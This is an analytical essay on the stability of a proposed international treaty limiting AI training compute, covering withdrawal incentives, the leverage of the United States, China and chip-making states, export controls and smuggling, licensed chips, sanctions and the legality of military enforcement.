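Suppose a government values joining and staying at 20, joining and later leaving at −5, and never joining at 0. If it thinks there is a 40% chance that it will later want to leave, joining is worth 10 on average (60% of 20 plus 40% of −5). If leaving would also mean giving up its chips, and the government therefore valued that outcome at −40, joining would be worth −4 on average and it would stay out.

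Suppose ten states have joined, and each has a 5% chance of leaving in any year. The chance that all ten are still members after five years is only about 8%. If harsher consequences for leaving reduce each state's yearly chance to 1%, this rises to about 60%. Losing one member in five years would hardly matter in most treaties, but it matters a great deal to Scher and colleagues, who think that a single country building superintelligence could kill everyone.

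Finke also argues for an easier exit because a government that feels trapped may break the agreement instead of leaving it, especially if the other members cannot shut down its chips. Canada and Uruguay did something similar when they legalised cannabis without leaving the drug treaties. An open withdrawal at least warns the other members, which a secret training project might not do.

The MIRI draft calls for the coalition to stop an outsider from building a rival data centre, so members should not need to leave to compete with it, as they do in Finke's scenario. If the coalition failed to stop the outsider, though, any member that withdrew to catch up would have to give up its chips first.

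The most obvious objection to the MIRI draft is that no major power would agree to give up its chips. The United States treats its lead in AI as a strategic advantage, and three days before the Shenzhen meeting it tightened its rules on remote access to advanced chips, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Neither the United States nor China would readily sign a treaty that could leave it without large AI data centres while its rival kept its own.

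Scher and colleagues accept that the political will does not exist, but they expect it to appear if leaders come to believe that superintelligence could cause human extinction. They argue that even a 10% chance should be enough. They add that only members could own large numbers of AI chips, so a country that refused to join would go without them. In the example above, if being denied chips made staying out worth −20 instead of 0, the government would join even if joining were worth −4.

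Denying chips to outsiders is a fairly good way to get smaller countries to join, provided the United States and China already have. It does not work for those two, because no coalition could deny chips to outsiders without them. They would join only if they feared superintelligence more than losing their chips.

Even if both did, the fear might not last. A government that signed out of fear could lose an election to one that thought the danger was exaggerated, and the new government would then decide whether to use the exit clause. In the Gambia and Hungary, new governments cancelled their predecessors' withdrawals from the International Criminal Court. A new government could equally take its country out of an AI treaty.

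The draft suggests other barriers to leaving that might be easier to accept. Under one, chips would need regular approval from several countries to keep working, and those countries could withhold it from a state that left. The state would lose the use of its chips but would not have to destroy them, so the others could switch them back on if it decided to stay after all.

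## Who could force a change in an AI training agreement, and who could enforce it

A state would gain little by threatening to leave if leaving meant surrendering its chips or having them stop working. No government has accepted such terms, so the cases below assume a weaker agreement that nearly every state has joined. It sets a ceiling on the computation used in training and lets states that leave keep their chips. The departing group wants a higher ceiling.

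All claims about these cases are inferences from current figures. As with other treaties, a coalition's threat to withdraw should work only if the coalition would do better outside the treaty than under the existing terms, and if the other parties would rather change the terms than continue without it.

### Five possible departures

The shares of computing power in the table come from Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, a collection of estimates by a research group that tracks AI hardware. The supply chain entries come from MIRI and from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*.

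| Who leaves | Share of AI computing power added since 2022 | Place in the chip supply chain | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | About 72% | Designs most AI chips | A higher ceiling, or the agreement ends |
| China | About 10% | Makes weaker chips in small numbers | A slightly higher ceiling, or the agreement ends |
| Both together | About 82% | Design most chips and buy most of them | A new agreement on their terms, or none |
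| Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands | Small | Make nearly all leading processors, most advanced memory and the essential machines | Compensation |
| A hundred states with few chips | Very small | None | Release only, with payments to a few |

The United States could make the strongest threat to withdraw. If it left, China would almost certainly stop obeying a limit that its main rival ignored. The other members would therefore have to choose between a higher limit and no limit, and those that feared superintelligence would probably accept the higher one.

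It is less clear that the United States would be better off outside the agreement, because China would start training larger models too. Finke cites an estimate that American models are only about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. Taiwan and South Korea could also refuse to supply new chips, but a refusal would not affect the chips already in American data centres. Both countries rely on the United States for military protection, so they would be unlikely to try.

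China could end the agreement just as surely, but it would have less to gain. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's leading AI computing power at the end of 2025. Epoch AI expects Huawei, the Chinese chip designer, to produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026.

China still has far more chips than it would need to break a low ceiling. Epoch's figures imply that it has the equivalent of about two million Nvidia H100s. Running at half speed, 1% of them could reach MIRI's proposed ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP in a little over a day. But after breaking the agreement, China would be competing with the United States, which has about seven times its computing power. China's threat to break the agreement would be more believable if it suspected American cheating or had found a way to train good models with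 fewer chips.

The two countries together would rarely need to leave, because under MIRI's draft they control the council that amends the treaty. A joint exit would help them if every party had to approve amendments, as it once helped the United States and the European Community in GATT. They could sign a new agreement with a higher ceiling and let the others choose whether to join.

The United States and China could not ignore other countries for long. Scher and colleagues estimate that a halt by the two, without enforcement elsewhere, would last a couple of years before the next country caught up.

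#### The states that make the chips

Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands have little AI computing power. But the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost every leading AI processor, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States dominate the market for the fast memory these processors need.

If all three states left and sold to anyone, the remaining parties would soon lose track of most chips. The world's AI computing capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to La Nación's *Estados Unidos concentra la mayor cantidad de centros de datos*, which summarises the Stanford report. At that rate, chips less than a year old provide about 70% of the total. Other members could not quickly replace the lost suppliers, because new factories take years to build, according to CNAS (2026),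 an American think tank.

The three states would still have little reason to leave, because most of their customers would be in the agreement. Five American companies own about 71% of the world's AI computing power. A more likely complaint is that a training limit reduces chip sales, and the other members could offer money or guaranteed orders without changing the limit.

The group would also be hard to hold together. Taiwan could not supply complete AI chips for long without Korean memory and Dutch machines, so one state that stayed in the agreement could obstruct the other two. American companies design most of the chips and could withhold their designs.

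#### A hundred states with few chips

A hundred states with little computing power would be like the thirty small states in the earlier example, which the others were better off letting leave. If the hundred left, they would escape inspections but have trouble buying chips. The remaining parties would still monitor nearly all the computing power they had monitored before.

The remaining parties would, however, have more territory to watch. MIRI warns that companies could move research to non-parties, and that members could secretly work with them. One state with cheap electricity and a good port might therefore matter more than the other ninety-nine. The remaining parties would have reason to offer that state a private deal, which would break up the group.

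MIRI also expects monitoring costs to burden small economies most, and suggests that richer members share them. Small states would probably have more success demanding money than demanding a higher ceiling on training, which few of them could use.

### Why a training limit may be fragile

MIRI argues that a single reckless project outside an AI agreement could undo the benefits of its members' caution. By contrast, a postal union that covers 94% of the world's mail is nearly as useful as one that covers all of it, and a drug treaty keeps much of its value when a few countries legalise cannabis.

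In the earlier example, the others lost 6 when a group with 6% of the activity left, so they refused a concession that would have meant losing 15. If that 6% were enough to build something catastrophic, they might lose 90 when the group left, and would do better to give way. A small group with enough chips could then have as much leverage as a large one.

Nobody knows how many chips a withdrawing coalition would need to force a change. About 2% of the world's total at the end of 2025 equaled some 440,000 H100s. Running at half their peak speed, those chips could finish a training run a thousand times larger than MIRI's ceiling in under two months. But governments that doubt such a run could be catastrophic would see the coalition's withdrawal as ordinary commercial competition and would offer much less to prevent it.

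The first months after a withdrawal may also matter more than under other treaties. A state that resumed training before its rivals might gain a lead they could never close, whereas the United States would have collected higher postal charges year after year had it left the postal treaty.

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, model two rival blocs that can each keep the present balance of power or abandon the agreement and race. They find that even a 10% risk of catastrophe could keep both blocs in the agreement, if winning the race is worth at most 1.5 times the present balance and the first to leave has at most a 75% chance of winning.

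A simplified version shows how much the head start matters. In it, the present balance is worth 1, winning is worth 1.5, and losing or catastrophe is worth 0. With a 75% chance of winning, leaving is worth about 1.13 before allowing for catastrophe, so staying is better if the risk of catastrophe is above about 11%. If the head start raises the chance of winning to 90%, that threshold rises to about 26%. A government that put the risk at 15% would stay if its chance of winning were 75% but leave if it were 90%.

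### Why outsiders may not get far

All of this assumes that the withdrawing state has chips. MIRI argues that a state without large numbers of them could not train a frontier model in a reasonable time. If the coalition included the United States, China and their close allies, a state outside it would be virtually unable to make the most advanced chips. Its existing chips would wear out or become obsolete.

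Suppose a state with 10% of the world's AI computing power leaves the agreement and can't buy any more chips. If the other members' capacity keeps growing 3.3-fold a year, the state's share falls to about 3% after one year and 1% after two. A training limit might slow that growth, since companies would have less use for new chips, and the state's share would then fall more slowly.

A state that left with a large stock of chips would therefore be most dangerous at the start. If the remaining parties got through the first year without a disaster, its threat would weaken and they would have less reason to offer new terms. A state that had never owned many chips would have little leverage from the beginning.

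### Denying chips and cloud access

The mildest step is to refuse to supply outsiders. In MIRI's plan, outsiders could not buy AI chips or the machines that make them. Inspectors would also monitor members' data centres for remote use by outsiders. States that joined could use the members' computers for approved purposes.

Chip production appears concentrated enough for inspectors to record every chip as it leaves the factory. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on the draft treaty, Scher (2025) estimates that about three factories make all the main processors, though he calls the number speculative.

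American export controls provide the best evidence of how well a chip ban holds. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that by the end of 2025 smugglers had brought chips equal to 660,000 H100s into China, about a third of the country's computing power. The estimate ranges from 290,000 to 1.6 million because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected.

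Epoch made the estimate in two ways. The first method added up alleged diversions from supply chains, adjusted for cases that investigators had missed, and gave a median of about 530,000. The second estimated sales by dealers inside China and gave a median of about 700,000. The similarity of the results is reassuring, though both methods relied on some of the same press reports.

American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of sending $2.5 billion in Nvidia chips to a front company that passed servers on to China. Trade records suggest another route through Malaysia. According to Epoch AI, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of matching exports.

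Chinese companies can also use advanced chips without importing them. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, has access to 36,000 advanced chips in Malaysia through a cloud company, according to NDTV's *How AI Is Rewriting The Global Technology Order*, which cites The Wall Street Journal. American rules generally allow this.

The United States then loosened its own controls. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell H200 chips to China, and officials issued the rule in January. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimates in *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) that the rule could permit exports of up to a million chips. That would probably be more computing power than smugglers had delivered by then, although actual sales could be lower.

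So the controls have slowed China without cutting it off. That might be enough for a government that wants to stay ahead, but not for an agreement meant to stop every large training run. If 1% of the smuggled chips, about 6,600, ended up in one hidden data centre, they could reach MIRI's ceiling in under four days. A run a thousand times larger would take them almost ten years, so a leak of 6,600 chips would be far less serious if only very large runs were dangerous.

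An agreement that included China should face less smuggling, because the largest buyer of smuggled chips would be helping to stop it. A joint ban may therefore work better against smaller states than the American record suggests, though that record is a better guide to what would happen if China left.

### Chips that need permission to run

Export controls do nothing about a chip that has already crossed the border. Aarne and Petrie describe chips with a built-in security processor that could stop them from running without a current licence. Governments would sign each licence cryptographically. If chips went missing, governments could decline to renew their licences, and the chips would stop working when those licences expired.

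How leaving affects a state depends on how many signatures a chip needs. Suppose five states can sign. If one signature is enough, a departing state that is one of the five can license its own chips and loses nothing by leaving. If a chip needs three, the departing state must persuade two others to sign. If a chip needs all five, any one state can shut down the chips of the other four.

Aarne and Petrie suggest that a signature from any one of a group of major states could be enough to keep chips working, so that no government could disable another's for political reasons. But this would also let the United States or China leave the agreement with working chips. A rule strict enough to prevent this would require each to trust the other with its data centres.

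Another design builds the training limit into the chips, which would block forbidden training runs. Only a large majority of the parties, or all of them, could change the limit. If a state left, the old limit would still apply to the chips it owned. A state that could make its own chips could gradually replace them with unrestricted ones, but the other parties would have time to react. Aarne and Petrie add that governments could spread out chip production so that no state or bloc could make chips alone.

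If one side secretly learned to disable these locks, it could train freely while its rival's chips stayed locked. Aarne and Petrie therefore think an agreement that relies on verification alone would probably be more stable. Under such an agreement, each side could respond to cheating at once by lifting its own limits on training.

Rivals would also suspect each other of hiding weaknesses in the design. To address this, each bloc could build its own security processor, and every chip would carry both and lock if the two disagreed. None of this exists yet in a form that rival governments would trust. Scher says current chips have major security problems when a hostile state owns them and has physical access to them.

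### Trade measures and sanctions

If a non-party obtained chips anyway, members could restrict trade with it. MIRI proposes banning imports of AI services from non-parties, so that companies there could not undercut members' companies by ignoring safety rules. This resembles the Montreal Protocol's ban on trade in CFCs, but online services are harder for customs officers to inspect than goods such as refrigerators.

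Members would also be giving up much more valuable trade than they did to protect the ozone layer. Scher compares a CFC market of around $10 billion with Nvidia's stock market value of $4 trillion in 2025. Comparing an industry's sales with a company's value overstates the gap, but it is still large.

The next steps in the draft are broader economic sanctions, asset freezes, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. MIRI points out that most countries with many advanced chips depend heavily on trade with the United States, China or both. Sanctions backed by both would be a serious threat to nearly any government. If the United States or China left the agreement, many states would hesitate to choose a side, and the country that left could veto any Security Council sanctions against it.

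### Protective actions

Under the MIRI draft, a state that leaves could face sabotage and military strikes, which the draft calls Protective Actions and treats as a last resort. Scher and colleagues would allow the same measures, as well as seizing chips, against any state or group credibly suspected of building superintelligence, inside or outside the agreement.

The draft requires the action to be necessary and proportionate, and to stop once the danger has passed. The acting state must publish its reasons and the conditions for ending the action, and may not use it to take territory or overthrow a government. Other parties promise not to retaliate.

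A state must normally try milder measures first, except in an emergency. The acting state would decide for itself what counts as an emergency, and the Executive Council would review the action only afterwards. Since the council decides by consensus, the United States or China could probably block a finding against itself.

Scher and colleagues cite attacks on Iran's nuclear programme and the 1998 bombing of Iraq as precedents. The United States and Israel reportedly used the Stuxnet computer virus to destroy Iranian centrifuges in 2010, and both countries bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. Neither Iran nor Iraq had nuclear weapons, so these attacks are weak evidence of whether anyone would attack a data centre in China or the United States.

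*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that attacks may be unnecessary, because racing to superintelligence would be so likely to cause a war that fear of one might deter states from racing once their leaders understood the danger. But a leader who doubts the danger may also doubt that anyone would go to war over it.

### What the law allows

Refusing to sell chips is the easiest of these measures to defend, because a state generally has no right to buy another's technology. But members of the World Trade Organization have agreed to limits on restricting trade with each other, so a member that refused to sell chips to another would probably have to invoke the organization's national security exception.

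Using force is much harder to justify. A treaty's training limit cannot bind a non-party without its consent. Article 2(4) of the UN Charter prohibits the threat or use of force against other states. The main exceptions are action authorised by the Security Council and self-defence under Article 51 "if an armed attack occurs".

The MIRI draft relies on Article 51, arguing that the speed and scale of the threat may require states to act first. Many lawyers accept self-defence against an imminent attack, but a training run is not an attack, and any harm from it might be unintended. In 1981 the Security Council condemned Israel for bombing an unfinished Iraqi reactor that Israel said would produce nuclear weapons.

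The parties also could not solve this by agreeing among themselves that a strike is not aggression. Their agreement would not bind the state they attacked, and under Article 103 of the UN Charter, the Charter prevails over other treaties.

The Security Council could provide a lawful route, since it can impose sanctions or authorise force against any state. If the United States and China both wanted action, they would still need seven more votes and no veto from Russia, France or the United Kingdom. That is difficult but possible against a small state, and impossible against a permanent member, which could veto the resolution itself.

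Scher and colleagues reply that states will act to protect themselves regardless of a treaty's terms. They argue that writing the threat into the treaty makes it a clearer deterrent and allows the treaty to restrict its misuse. This is a reasonable argument about deterrence, but it does not make a strike legal.

### Whether enforcement could last

The states willing to enforce the agreement might not stay united. Each would gain by continuing to trade while the others enforced the rules. The United States approved chip sales to China even though it had designed the export controls itself, and nuclear suppliers made an exception for India when they wanted better relations with it. A chip-making state facing a recession could easily ask for an exception too.

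MIRI argues that an agreement can be useful without every country, because a partial ban can still slow a dangerous project and make it easier to find. It hopes shared computing power and gradual commitments would attract more members. The argument is convincing when the missing countries are not the United States or China, which MIRI says are necessary.

The decline in the computation needed for training is a slower problem but may be a more serious one. If the computation needed for a given level of capability keeps falling threefold a year, training a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today will take about 4 × 10²¹ in five years. Sixteen H100s, the largest group the draft would leave unmonitored, could do that in six days, and export controls cannot stop outsiders from obtaining that many chips.

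If the draft's ban on some AI research slowed the annual improvement from threefold to 1.5-fold, then after five years the same sixteen chips would need about six months. But progress is not always steady. Scher and colleagues cite research finding that the transformer, the design behind most current language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven on its own.

A research ban would be hard to enforce on non-parties. MIRI's plan would forbid members' citizens and companies from funding, teaching or otherwise assisting the banned work anywhere, and would pay former AI developers to work on safer projects. MIRI expects that a country with few chips would need many years of research to overcome that disadvantage. Scher concedes that verifying the research ban and finding small data centres are two of the plan's weak points.

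### If members cannot stop one another

Finke assumes that none of this enforcement would work against the major powers. Members could not halt one another's training, and material penalties for breaking the agreement would be minor. Members would comply mainly to protect their reputations. Finke calls this the pessimistic case and hopes that governments will eventually hold keys to each other's AI infrastructure.

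The assumption seems realistic for the United States and China, at least with current chips. It is too pessimistic for most other countries, because the two could together cut them off from chips. An agreement could therefore be strict for nearly all its members but close to voluntary for the United States and China, which matter most.

A damaged reputation harms a state, for example by leaving it with fewer new treaties, but governments have often accepted that harm. Finke adds that reputation would matter more if countries with advanced AI still gained from trading with those without it, which is uncertain. A government that expected its AI to make foreign partners unnecessary would have little reason to care about its reputation with them.
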